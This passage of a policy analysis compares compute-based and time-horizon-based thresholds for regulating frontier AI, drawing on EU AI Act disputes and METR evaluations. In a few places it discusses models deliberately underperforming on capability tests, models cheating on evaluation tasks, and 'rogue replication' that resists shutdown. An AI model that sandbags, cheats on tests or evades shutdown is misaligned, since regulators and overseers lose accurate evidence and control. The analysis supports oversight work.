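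The American threshold of 10^26 may also miss capable models. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25. If both are right, GPT-5 was below the threshold. Yet GPT-5 had the longest time horizon METR had published when it was released in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the 10^26 threshold. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is low-precision, and the true figure could be well above 10^26, so this is weaker evidence than the DeepSeek case.

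More compute has not always produced a more capable model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers attribute this to Grok 4 lacking the algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. Those companies were using much of their compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to a large run.

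A model can also improve after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning, better tools and similar enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the upper end, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the European threshold, could perform like one trained with 10^26.

Computation at the time of use has a similar effect. OpenAI's o1 and o3 do better on hard problems because they work through them at length before answering. Letting the same model work for longer improves its answers without adding to its training compute, so the model stays on the same side of a legal threshold. Epoch excludes reasoning models from its benchmark method because their scores no longer have the usual relation to training compute.

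There are no good public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. These models almost certainly used more than 10^25 FLOP and probably more than 10^26. But outsiders can't say how much more, so they can't check whether the most capable models are still the ones with the most training compute.

### The European dispute over 10^25

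Pressure to change the EU's 10^25 threshold began before the associated duties took effect. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in MLex, a regulatory news service, in July that the Commission would brief national governments in September on plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher number to lighten the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Commission can change the number by delegated act, without a new law, and preferred to handle this separately from its wider simplification of EU digital rules.

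That October, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published six reports on the regulation of general-purpose models, including work on the compute thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Six months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though experts and EU governments had asked for one, and that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months.

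The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, and simpler paperwork for smaller companies. It mentions no change to the compute threshold, and the Commission's page on the amended Act still refers to a compute threshold. Full enforcement for general-purpose models began on 2 August. It is unclear whether the Commission has since decided to revise the threshold.

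Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would have exceeded a threshold of 10^26. A threshold of 2.5 × 10^25 would have been enough to exclude Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2, from France's leading AI company, which are estimated at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would also have excluded GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and probably several other models that were near the frontier in 2025.

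DeepSeek's V3 is already below the current threshold of 10^25, so raising it would not cover the model. To cover V3, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^24, which would also bring in many ordinary models. Epoch had found at least 324 models above 10^23 by May 2025. Although 10^23 is much lower still, the count shows how quickly the number of covered models grows as the threshold falls.

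Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving a compute threshold in either direction. More efficient training favors a lower threshold, because developers can reach a given capability with less compute. Cheaper computing favors a higher one, because it brings in smaller companies, which bear the burden less easily and cost more to supervise. A better understanding of the models could also justify a higher threshold, if those just above the current one turn out to pose little risk. France and Germany were reportedly concerned about the burden on companies, but that concern doesn't address the efficiency argument for a lower threshold. The Commission therefore can't infer from the word "outdated" whether to raise or lower the threshold.

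### Whether a rough filter is good enough

The main defence of compute thresholds is that they only have to be a first filter. Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but argue that regulators still need an easy way to decide which models to examine, early enough to act before release. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and a supplier of computing power can help verify it, whereas capability tests need a model that is at least partly trained. On this view, crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer testing, and the test results should determine which safety measures the developer has to take.

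This is a good answer to the complaint that the thresholds cover too many models, as long as the first step puts little burden on developers. A company that posed little danger but had to report under the US executive order lost some time on paperwork and disclosure. In Europe the requirements are heavier. The provider of a wrongly classified model must evaluate it, secure it against theft, and meet duties on systemic risks and serious incidents. The provider can contest the classification, but this helps only if the Commission accepts its argument.

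Regulators can still prioritize among the models above the threshold when they enforce the rules. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes a researcher at the advocacy group SaferAI who wants regulators to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That would keep the Commission's workload manageable however outdated the 10^25 threshold becomes. But the other providers would still have all the same duties, without knowing how strictly the Commission would enforce them.

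The defence is weaker for models that a threshold misses. A later test can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but nobody runs that test on models below it. As a safeguard, the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk. But officials must first notice that a model like DeepSeek's R1 is unusually capable, and the compute threshold doesn't help them do that. Under a law without this power, such a model falls outside the rules.

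A fixed compute threshold becomes a less useful filter as it ages, even if it misses no model it should catch. In 2023, a model above 10^25 was one of the handful most likely to have abilities that nobody had seen before. In 2026, a notification shows only that the model used at least about half as much training compute as GPT-4. Epoch concludes that regulators who use compute thresholds must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Even Heim and Koessler, who make the best-developed case for compute as a rough filter, call for updating the threshold.

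## Why compute thresholds and capability thresholds drift differently

A fixed compute threshold such as 10^25 operations goes out of date because growing training budgets are a reason to raise it, while more efficient training is a reason to lower it. A time-horizon threshold doesn't need to be lowered as training becomes more efficient, because it refers to what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But it drifts for other reasons, and it is much harder to apply before a model exists.

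### Two movements behind one number

According to Heim and Koessler, training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. To keep a compute threshold in step with the largest training runs, a legislature would therefore have to quadruple it every year. If the threshold were meant to mark a constant level of capability, the legislature would have to lower it as algorithmic efficiency improved and developers needed less compute to reach that level. If a capability takes C operations to reach today and efficiency improves r-fold a year, it will take C / r^n operations after n years.

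The table starts from 10^25 operations and gives the threshold that each aim would require.

| Years later | To keep pace with the largest runs (4-fold growth) | To mark the same capability (3-fold efficiency gains) | To mark the same capability (6-fold efficiency gains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
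| 3 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After three years, a threshold left at 10^25 is 64 times too low to keep pace with the largest runs. It is also too high to mark the original capability, by a factor of 27 at the slower efficiency rate and 216 at the faster one.

The two efficiency rates in the table are assumptions, and the true rate is hard to determine. Comparing two models gives a rough check. GPT-4 was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, with about 3.3 × 10^24. If the two were equally capable, the compute needed for that capability fell 6.4-fold, or about 2.9-fold a year. DeepSeek-V3 was probably the better model, so the rate would be somewhat higher.

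Comparing V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 gives a very different answer. Llama 3.1 was released five months earlier and used more than 11 times as much compute, so treating the two as equals would imply efficiency gains of about 350-fold a year. The comparison reflects differences in efficiency between developers, which at any one time can be as large as a couple of years of ordinary progress. A threshold adjusted for the average developer would still be too high for the most efficient ones.

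Efficiency may now be improving much faster. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

A simple model turns this into a rate of efficiency improvement. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of compute times efficiency, and compute grows fourfold a year throughout. If efficiency used to improve threefold a year, the combined gain was 12-fold. Doubling the pace of progress means squaring that, to 144-fold. Compute still contributes a factor of four, so efficiency would have to improve 36-fold, and a capability that required 10^25 operations would need 2.8 × 10^23 a year later. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, efficiency would improve about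 sixfold a year. "Efficiency" here includes better data and better reinforcement learning, so it is broader than the usual meaning of the term. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic's compute grew at the industry's rate.

### Putting efficiency into the unit

Effective compute is an attempt to correct for all this. It is the training compute a developer used, multiplied by how efficient its methods are compared with those of a reference date:

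E = C × A

Here C is the number of operations and A is the efficiency factor, which equals 1 for the reference methods. If the reference is GPT-4 and DeepSeek's methods were 6.4 times as efficient, V3 has an effective compute of 2.1 × 10^25. V3 would then exceed a European threshold expressed in this unit, although its actual compute is a third of 10^25. The number in the law could stay the same while more efficient methods reduced the operations needed to reach it.

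Heim and Koessler regard effective compute as a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. The difficulty is in measuring A. The factor of 6.4 came from assuming that V3 and GPT-4 are equally capable, and replacing that assumption with a measurement would require testing both models. Effective compute would then be a capability test result converted into operations, and A would depend on the test, since a method that reduces the compute needed for mathematical ability may do little for other abilities. A developer can estimate A before a large run by training small models with old and new methods, but gains at small scale don't always carry over to larger models.

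The perplexity of a base model (the model after the main training run) would be a measure somewhere between compute and capability. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure about the next token as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. More compute and better algorithms both lower perplexity, so it would reflect efficiency gains that a count of operations does not capture. A regulator could measure it on a secret text as soon as the main run ended, without agent tools or human timings.

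Perplexity leaves out everything a developer does after the main training run, including the further training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1. Comparing models that divide text into tokens differently also requires a common unit, such as the error per character. Better prediction tends to go with greater capability, but it would be even harder to say which perplexity is dangerous than which time horizon is.

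### What a compute threshold is for, and when to change it

Heim and Koessler see compute thresholds mainly as a first filter, but they would also allow precautionary safety measures above the threshold, as long as a developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) places compute thresholds in a larger scheme where capability thresholds are the main trigger for further safety measures. A risk threshold should underlie both, setting how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Under American aviation rules, for example, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not have a probability above one in a billion per flight hour. Estimates of AI risk are far too unreliable for such a limit to decide cases directly, so the paper recommends using risk thresholds to help choose the capability thresholds.

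Heim and Koessler treat efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a compute threshold may have to fall, because the danger from a given capability can change too. If society gets better at resisting cyberattacks, a model of the same ability poses less risk, and the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but they also make lowering it more burdensome, because they put capable models within reach of universities and small companies, where the duties weigh more heavily.

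The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to take "increased hardware efficiency" into account when it amends the compute threshold, but cheaper chips don't make a model trained with 10^25 operations more dangerous. Heim and Koessler suspect that the drafters confused cheaper hardware with more efficient training.

They recommend checking at least every couple of months whether a compute threshold needs changing. They also suggest that regulators could set it about ten times lower than current models would justify, to allow for later improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In 2024 they expected such improvements to be limited, and unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. GPT-5 fits that expectation poorly, because it set a time-horizon record with probably less training compute than GPT-4.5. But the two models were probably not several generations apart in compute,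 so the expectation may still hold for larger gaps.

### What moves in a time-horizon threshold

An eight-hour time horizon on a given task suite represents the same measured ability whether the developer used 10^24 operations or 10^27. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1, which are similar in ability but probably on opposite sides of the European compute threshold, should get similar time horizons. When more models exceed a risk-based time-horizon threshold, the rule is working as intended. The regulator may need more staff, but growth in the number of models alone is no reason to move the threshold.

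A change in society's defences is a reason to change a capability threshold. Suppose that breaking into a type of industrial control system takes a skilled attacker 20 hours, and that lawmakers will tolerate models that succeed at most 20% of the time. On METR's logistic curve with a slope of k = 1, the chance of success is 1/(1 + 20/h), which reaches 20% at a time horizon h of five hours. If operators then harden their systems so that the attack takes 80 hours, the limit rises to 20 hours. If instead somebody publishes a tool that cuts the attack to 10 hours, the limit falls to two and a half hours.

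In this example the right number of hours varies eightfold, although the tolerated risk stays the same and the AI models need not change. The calculation also assumes that a time horizon measured on a general task suite predicts success at break-ins, which it may not do well.

The other source of drift is that a model's time horizon can rise after release without any change to its weights. Better agent software can help it keep track of a long project, or a larger running budget can let it try several approaches.

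A larger budget can raise a model's time horizon considerably. Suppose a model with a four-hour time horizon and k = 1 makes four attempts at each task, and an automatic check picks out a correct answer. The model then fails a task only if all four attempts fail. On tasks of about 21 hours, each attempt has a 16% chance of success, so all four fail about half the time. Four times the budget has therefore raised the time horizon from four hours to about 21.

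This is close to a best case, because it assumes a perfect check and attempts that succeed or fail independently. Real models fail some tasks on every attempt. GPT-5 did so on about a third of the tasks near its own time horizon, where more attempts would not have helped. Still, if a statute sets a threshold of eight hours without specifying the tools and budget, much of the result depends on the choices of whoever runs the test.

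A time-horizon threshold also leaves open who is responsible when a model's horizon increases after release. Suppose the threshold is eight hours, a developer releases a model at six, and another company's software raises it to nine the following year. The developer has done nothing new, and it can't recall the weights if it published them. Heim and Koessler argue that even compute thresholds should reflect what finished systems can do with their enhancements, since users will eventually have those abilities. For a time-horizon threshold, this suggests testing with the best tools available and leaving a margin for better ones. However, the margin would also bring in models that would never have reached eight hours.

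Better testing can also change a model's score, so the model may cross the threshold even though its behavior hasn't changed.

### Before training and after it

A time horizon has a steadier meaning than training compute, but nobody knows a model's time horizon until the model exists. A law that requires a licence before training starts, or security against theft during training, only works if it uses a quantity that developers can calculate in advance, such as training compute. A developer could forecast a time horizon from its earlier models, but a forecast that is off by one doubling can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. By the time the test result arrives, the developer may have been using the model internally for weeks.

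Time horizons are also easier to dispute than operation counts, which engineers with the same training records should agree on, apart from questions about what to include. Evaluators testing the same model can choose different tools, budgets and rules on cheating and get different results, each with a wide confidence interval. A developer whose estimate is just above the threshold therefore has a strong incentive to ask for another test.

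Deliberate underperformance can also make test scores understate a model's capability. Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds fairly hard to evade, because a developer who cuts training compute generally gets a weaker and therefore less risky model. But a developer could lower a test score while keeping the full capability for its customers, by withholding its best tools from the evaluators or training the model to fail tasks that look like tests. A model might also hold back without its developer's knowledge. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may reward artificially low estimates of risk, and capability thresholds create the same incentive to produce low scores.

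A model just above the threshold needs to underperform only slightly to fall below it. A model with a ten-hour time horizon would pass as an eight-hour one (again with k = 1) if its success rate on ten-hour tasks fell from 50% to 44%. In METR's usual six runs per task, that is a drop from an average of three successes to about 2.7. An evaluator could not distinguish this drop from chance using the scores alone. To detect it, a regulator would need access to the model's reasoning, its training records, or versions from earlier in training.

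### Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one

A dispute of this kind arose in 2026 over a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company had committed to extra precautions by the time AI sped up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that the company planned by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happened inside its AI development. Like a time horizon, this threshold depends on an estimate that experts can dispute.

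In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached the threshold. It was less sure in the private version of the report, where it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

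METR's larger study, for which its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, appeared on 5 November. Its best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or to 3. The threshold of 2 is well inside that range, so the study could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

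The public part of the evidence is sensitive to the method. It consists mainly of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. A regulator with only the public models would have got a lower figure.

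The philosopher Toby Ord objects that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Rodriguez considers this a fair reading of the test scores, but cites AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that the scores were not METR's main reason, just the part that the public can see.

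METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This worry is reasonable and would remain if the threshold were law. A regulator could demand the evidence, but rival companies and the public would still have to take the regulator's decision largely on trust.

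A threshold defined as a rate of progress also depends on the period used for comparison. METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster than it was. The problem could be worse if a law compared each year with the one before. A company that doubled its pace and kept it up would score 2 in the first year and 1 in the second, so it would drop below the threshold while still advancing at twice its original pace.

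Anthropic used a forecast to decide whether it had met the threshold. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 2 November the company told investors it might meet the threshold imminently, and warned that it receives data on the pace of progress late. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic says it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

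Anthropic has moved the main training run of its next model from November to January. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave higher safety and security standards as the reason and said that no incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). A company can make such a decision based on a forecast and unpublished evidence. An agency that ordered the same delay would probably have to defend its estimate against the developer's experts, and with a range of 1.3 to 3 around a threshold of 2, it could easily lose.

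## A fixed number written into statute

A legislature can set the threshold in advance by writing a number of hours into the statute. Suppose an act requires a licence to release any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours. The legislature has chosen the number, the success rate and the duty. Evaluators then test each new model to determine whether its developer needs a licence. If 40 later looks too low or too high, only the legislature can change it, by passing another act.

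The choice of success rate affects how soon models reach the number. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at a 50% success rate and about 30 minutes at 80%. METR finds very similar trends at the two rates, so with a gap of that size, the frontier would reach a given number of hours at 80% about 10 months later than at 50% if the doubling time d is four months, and 17 months later if d is seven months.

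The rules of the test can also determine whether a model crosses a statutory threshold. METR counted 14 of the model's runs as failures because the model had cheated, and its main estimate included seven tasks that it had identified as problematic. If METR had accepted the successful cheating and dropped those tasks, its estimate would have risen to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR had good reasons to reject the cheating, but a four-hour threshold would fall between the two estimates.

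### The case for a fixed number

With a fixed number, a company planning next year's model knows what threshold will apply when the model is finished, whatever its competitors release in the meantime. It has to estimate only the model's time horizon.

Elected legislators also decide the number themselves. This matters a great deal if the law bans building systems above the threshold, and little if it only requires filling in a form. A statutory number is hard to change quietly in either direction. A company that wants to raise it from 40 hours to 80 has to persuade a majority to vote for the change in public, and so does anyone who wants to lower it.

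The argument from democratic authority is weaker for a frontier-based threshold, because the threshold's effect can change a lot without a vote. The EU's 10^25 threshold covered four known models when negotiators agreed on it and more than thirty when the duties began, although nobody had voted to widen its coverage.

Research on regulating frontier AI partly supports a fixed number. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, to specific rules, such as a duty to follow a named evaluation protocol. Compared with principles, specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they are less adaptable, so they can go out of date quickly, and they can encourage box-ticking.

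Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, while regulators and third parties closely monitor compliance, and moving towards rules over time. They assume, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with some uncertainty. They accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

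This advice doesn't necessarily rule out a threshold as specific as 40 hours, because the threshold determines who has duties, and the duties themselves can still be broad. An act could require every developer with a model above 40 hours to keep the model's risks acceptably low, and let the regulator judge how well each developer does so. An outdated number would then do less damage, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold could comply with little effort. A ban lacks this flexibility, so if the number is wrong, the act forbids a harmless model or allows a dangerous one.

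### How long the number lasts

If a legislature sets the threshold at m times the current frontier, the frontier reaches it after d × log2(m) months. The table shows this time for several values of m.

| Margin above the frontier | d = 2.9 months | d = 4 months | d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 10 months | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100-fold | 19 months | 27 months | 47 months |
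| 1,000-fold | 29 months | 40 months | 70 months |

For a fixed threshold to last five years, the margin would have to be about 380-fold if the time horizon doubles every 7 months, 33,000-fold if it doubles every 4 months and 1.7 million-fold if it doubles every 2.9 months.

Even a margin that large would not keep a frontier-based threshold useful for five years. The law is meant to cover the most advanced models, but the threshold covers none until the frontier reaches it. Suppose lawmakers consider the threshold useful from the day the first model crosses it until the frontier is ten times the threshold, when many ordinary models will also be above it. That period lasts 13 months at d = 4 and 23 months at d = 7, and a larger margin delays it without making it longer. With a margin of 33,000 and d = 4, the law would cover nothing for five years and then work as intended for about one year.

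For a risk-based threshold, the same formula gives the time available to prepare. The threshold doesn't become obsolete when models cross it, because that is when the law's requirements are meant to apply. A short interval is still a problem, since the regulator needs time to hire staff and developers need time to secure their models, but raising the threshold would not delay the arrival of dangerous models.

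A fixed threshold also has to be testable, and testing gets harder the further the threshold is above the frontier. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated how long a time horizon its task suite could measure by constructing an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. This agent's time horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven problematic tasks, although picking the luckiest agent on each task pushes the result upward. A threshold of ten times GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's own time horizon would have been 27 hours, and METR had very few tasks longer than 20 hours. A legislature can pass an act before the test exists, but somebody then has to build the test before models reach the threshold.

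### How fast a legislature can change the number

The legislature can amend the act when the number goes out of date, but this can take months. The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed the AI Act, is dated 19 November 2025. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. According to the law firm Steptoe, the changes entered into force on 27 July, a little over eight months after the proposal.

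The frontier grows 4-fold in eight months at d = 4 and 2.2-fold at d = 7. To have a new number in force by the time the frontier reached 40 hours, a legislature would therefore have to publish its proposal when the frontier was at 10 hours if d = 4, or 18 hours if d = 7.

Eight months was quick for an EU law, partly because the Commission described the amendments as technical and saw no policy options worth comparing in an impact assessment. The legislators also faced a deadline, since many of the AI Act's remaining provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and they made the changes take effect on the third day after publication. A dispute over which companies need a licence would probably take longer. But the Omnibus changed dozens of provisions, and a bill that changed a single number might pass faster if the parties agreed on it. The eight months also exclude preparation. The process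 took more than ten months from the opening of the Commission's call for evidence in mid-September 2025, enough for 6-fold growth at d = 4.

The Digital Omnibus on AI left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. Its adopted text amends no article between Articles 50 and 56, and the threshold is in Article 51. According to Steptoe, the new law also does not suspend or defer the duties that already apply to general-purpose models.

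The legislature had the AI Act open for eight months and left the 10^25 threshold unchanged, although several governments and experts had already called for a different number. It probably did so because the Commission can change the threshold without a new law and had preferred to deal with it separately, not out of neglect. The Omnibus keeps that power in place. If the statute had truly fixed the number, the same omission would have left 10^25 in force until the next amending act. Legislators who reopen a law can correct the number, but they may use the opportunity for something more urgent, in this case mainly the deadlines for high-risk systems.

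### Choosing a number by forecast

Amendments take months, so legislators who want a number based on the frontier have to set it for a future date, using a forecast. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Her median already included growth slightly faster than the long-run trend.

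On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she called the forecast "much too conservative". Claude Opus 4.6 had been released in February, and she put little weight on its exact score and more on the underlying results. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

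The first forecast implies a doubling time of about five months over the year, starting from the five hours measured in January, and the second implies less than three. In January, a legislature that wanted a threshold the frontier would probably not cross in 2026 might have chosen 40 hours, the top of Cotra's range. By March, Cotra expected the frontier to pass 40 hours long before December.

But Cotra's second forecast may prove worse than her first. Benjamin Todd's later estimate of 30 to 40 hours lies within her January range and far below 100 hours. Todd's figure is not a measurement either, so nobody can yet say which of her forecasts was closer. A legislature that rushed to correct its threshold in March could have moved it in the wrong direction or much too far. Cotra knows the benchmark well, yet her median rose more than fourfold in seven weeks, so a committee of legislators is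 unlikely to do better over a year or two.

Longer forecasts have done no better so far. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), sent to the US government in March of that year, extrapolated that AI systems would handle month-long tasks within five years. If the trends measured since then continue, frontier systems would handle tasks of one work month between May 2027 and April 2028. That is consistent with "within five years", but lawmakers who assumed they had the full five years would have been wrong by two to three years.

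### Where a risk-based number could come from

A risk-based threshold doesn't depend on a forecast, but someone has to say how many hours are dangerous. METR has come closest to doing so, in its reports on individual models. After evaluating GPT-5, it found that further incremental development was unlikely to create either of two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the resources to run independently of people and keeps others from shutting it down.

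METR put a number on this kind of judgement for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by estimating how capable OpenAI's models could become within six months if past trends held. It resampled its data many times, each time combining a plausible growth rate with a plausible starting horizon. It also moved the start back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had equally capable models in house before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the results, which METR treated as the worst case, was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR rounded this up generously to an upper bound of 20 hours, and judged even that to be below the level a model would need to pose catastrophic risk in either of these two ways.

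METR based its argument on reliability. At a 50% time horizon of 20 hours, an agent would fail most of the time on longer tasks, and METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, so the agent would often fail at a day's work. A tenfold speed-up requires people to spend no more than a tenth of the time they used to. But reviewing and correcting code written by an AI probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas, so the agents would have to work almost without oversight. Rogue replication would require even more reliability, because the system would face people trying to detect and stop it.

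METR also cited the gap between benchmarks and real work. Agents that solved hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In early 2025, when the best models had time horizons of about an hour, METR found that AI made experienced open-source developers little or no more productive.

The forecast in this argument has held up less well than the judgement about risk. Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours by April 2026, above METR's worst case for that month and close to its upper bound. This doesn't refute METR's calculation, which concerned OpenAI's models and assumed no break in the trend. But Anthropic's result still matters for a statute, which would apply to every developer.

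The judgement that 20 hours is not enough for a tenfold speed-up looks sound so far. METR later studied Anthropic, whose models had reached around 20 hours or more, and found that they were improving about twice as fast as before. The range was wide, and faster model progress is not the same as faster researchers, but nothing in the study suggests a factor of ten.

None of this establishes where a legislature should put a threshold. METR named a level that it considered too low for catastrophe but did not say which level would be high enough. Its assessment also left out misuse, chemical and biological weapons, and persuasion, so a model with a time horizon of five hours could be dangerous for reasons that METR did not examine. Some of the evidence for the 20-hour bound is confidential. OpenAI gave METR private information about the assumptions behind the bound, and METR did not independently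 verify the company's assurances. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the report's conclusions, but a legislature that copied the number could not show the public all the evidence for it.

Lawmakers could still use 20 hours more modestly, to mark where a published safety argument stops applying. An independent evaluator has explained why two kinds of catastrophe are unlikely below that threshold, so the developer of a model above it would have to supply a new explanation. That would justify a duty to test and report, but hardly a ban. The frontier has probably passed 20 hours already, so the threshold would apply to current models.

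METR itself now approaches the problem differently. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to examine a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research, none of which is measured in hours. For weapons and cyberattacks, METR's 2025 submission to the US government recommended that the standards agency NIST lead work on how developers should measure dangerous capabilities, with help from federal experts in each field. That work might measure how much a system helps people with the steps of a dangerous task, which would also give a threshold in a unit other than hours.

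Cotra suggests that a particular task length might matter in itself. A software project that takes months is largely a bundle of shorter tasks, whereas an hour of debugging can't usefully be divided among several people. If most long projects are like this, AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on work of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces. A threshold at about two work weeks would then mark a real change in what AI systems can do, regardless of what the most capable systems could do at the time.

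She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Her argument also concerns agents that succeed consistently, while time horizons are usually measured at a 50% success rate. If a project had ten consecutive steps and no retries, an agent with a 50% chance of success at each step would complete it about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 80% for an agent with a 98% chance at each step. So a statute that adopted 80 hours for this reason would need to specify a success rate much higher than 50%, and evaluators can't yet measure time horizons reliably at such rates.

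## A threshold pegged to the current frontier or to a growth schedule

A fixed number can go out of date faster than a legislature can amend it, so an act could contain a formula that changes the number automatically. A pegged threshold is calculated from the longest time horizon measured so far, so it depends on measuring the frontier well. A scheduled threshold changes only with the date, for instance by doubling every six months, and depends on a good forecast of the frontier's growth.

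### How the peg works

A pegged threshold follows the formula

H(t) = k × F(t − lag)

H(t) is the threshold at time t, and F is the frontier, the best time horizon of any model. The lag is the number of months between the measurement the law uses and the date the threshold applies. The threshold is k times the measured frontier. With k = 0.5, no lag and a frontier of 16 hours, the threshold is 8 hours, and the law covers every model with at least half the best time horizon.

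Some lag is unavoidable because evaluators need weeks to test a model and an agency then has to publish the new threshold. If the frontier doubles every d months, the lag lowers the threshold by a factor of 2^(lag/d). The table shows the lagged threshold for k = 0.5 as a share of the frontier on the day the threshold applies.

| Lag | d = 2.9 months | d = 4 months | d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
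| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 months | 19% | 25% | 34% |
| 12 months | 3% | 6% | 15% |

An act that sets the threshold at half the frontier but uses last year's measurement would therefore put it at about a sixteenth of the current frontier if d = 4. The lag also means that when growth speeds up, the threshold falls further behind the frontier and the law covers more models. Some of those models become exempt if the frontier stalls and the threshold catches up.

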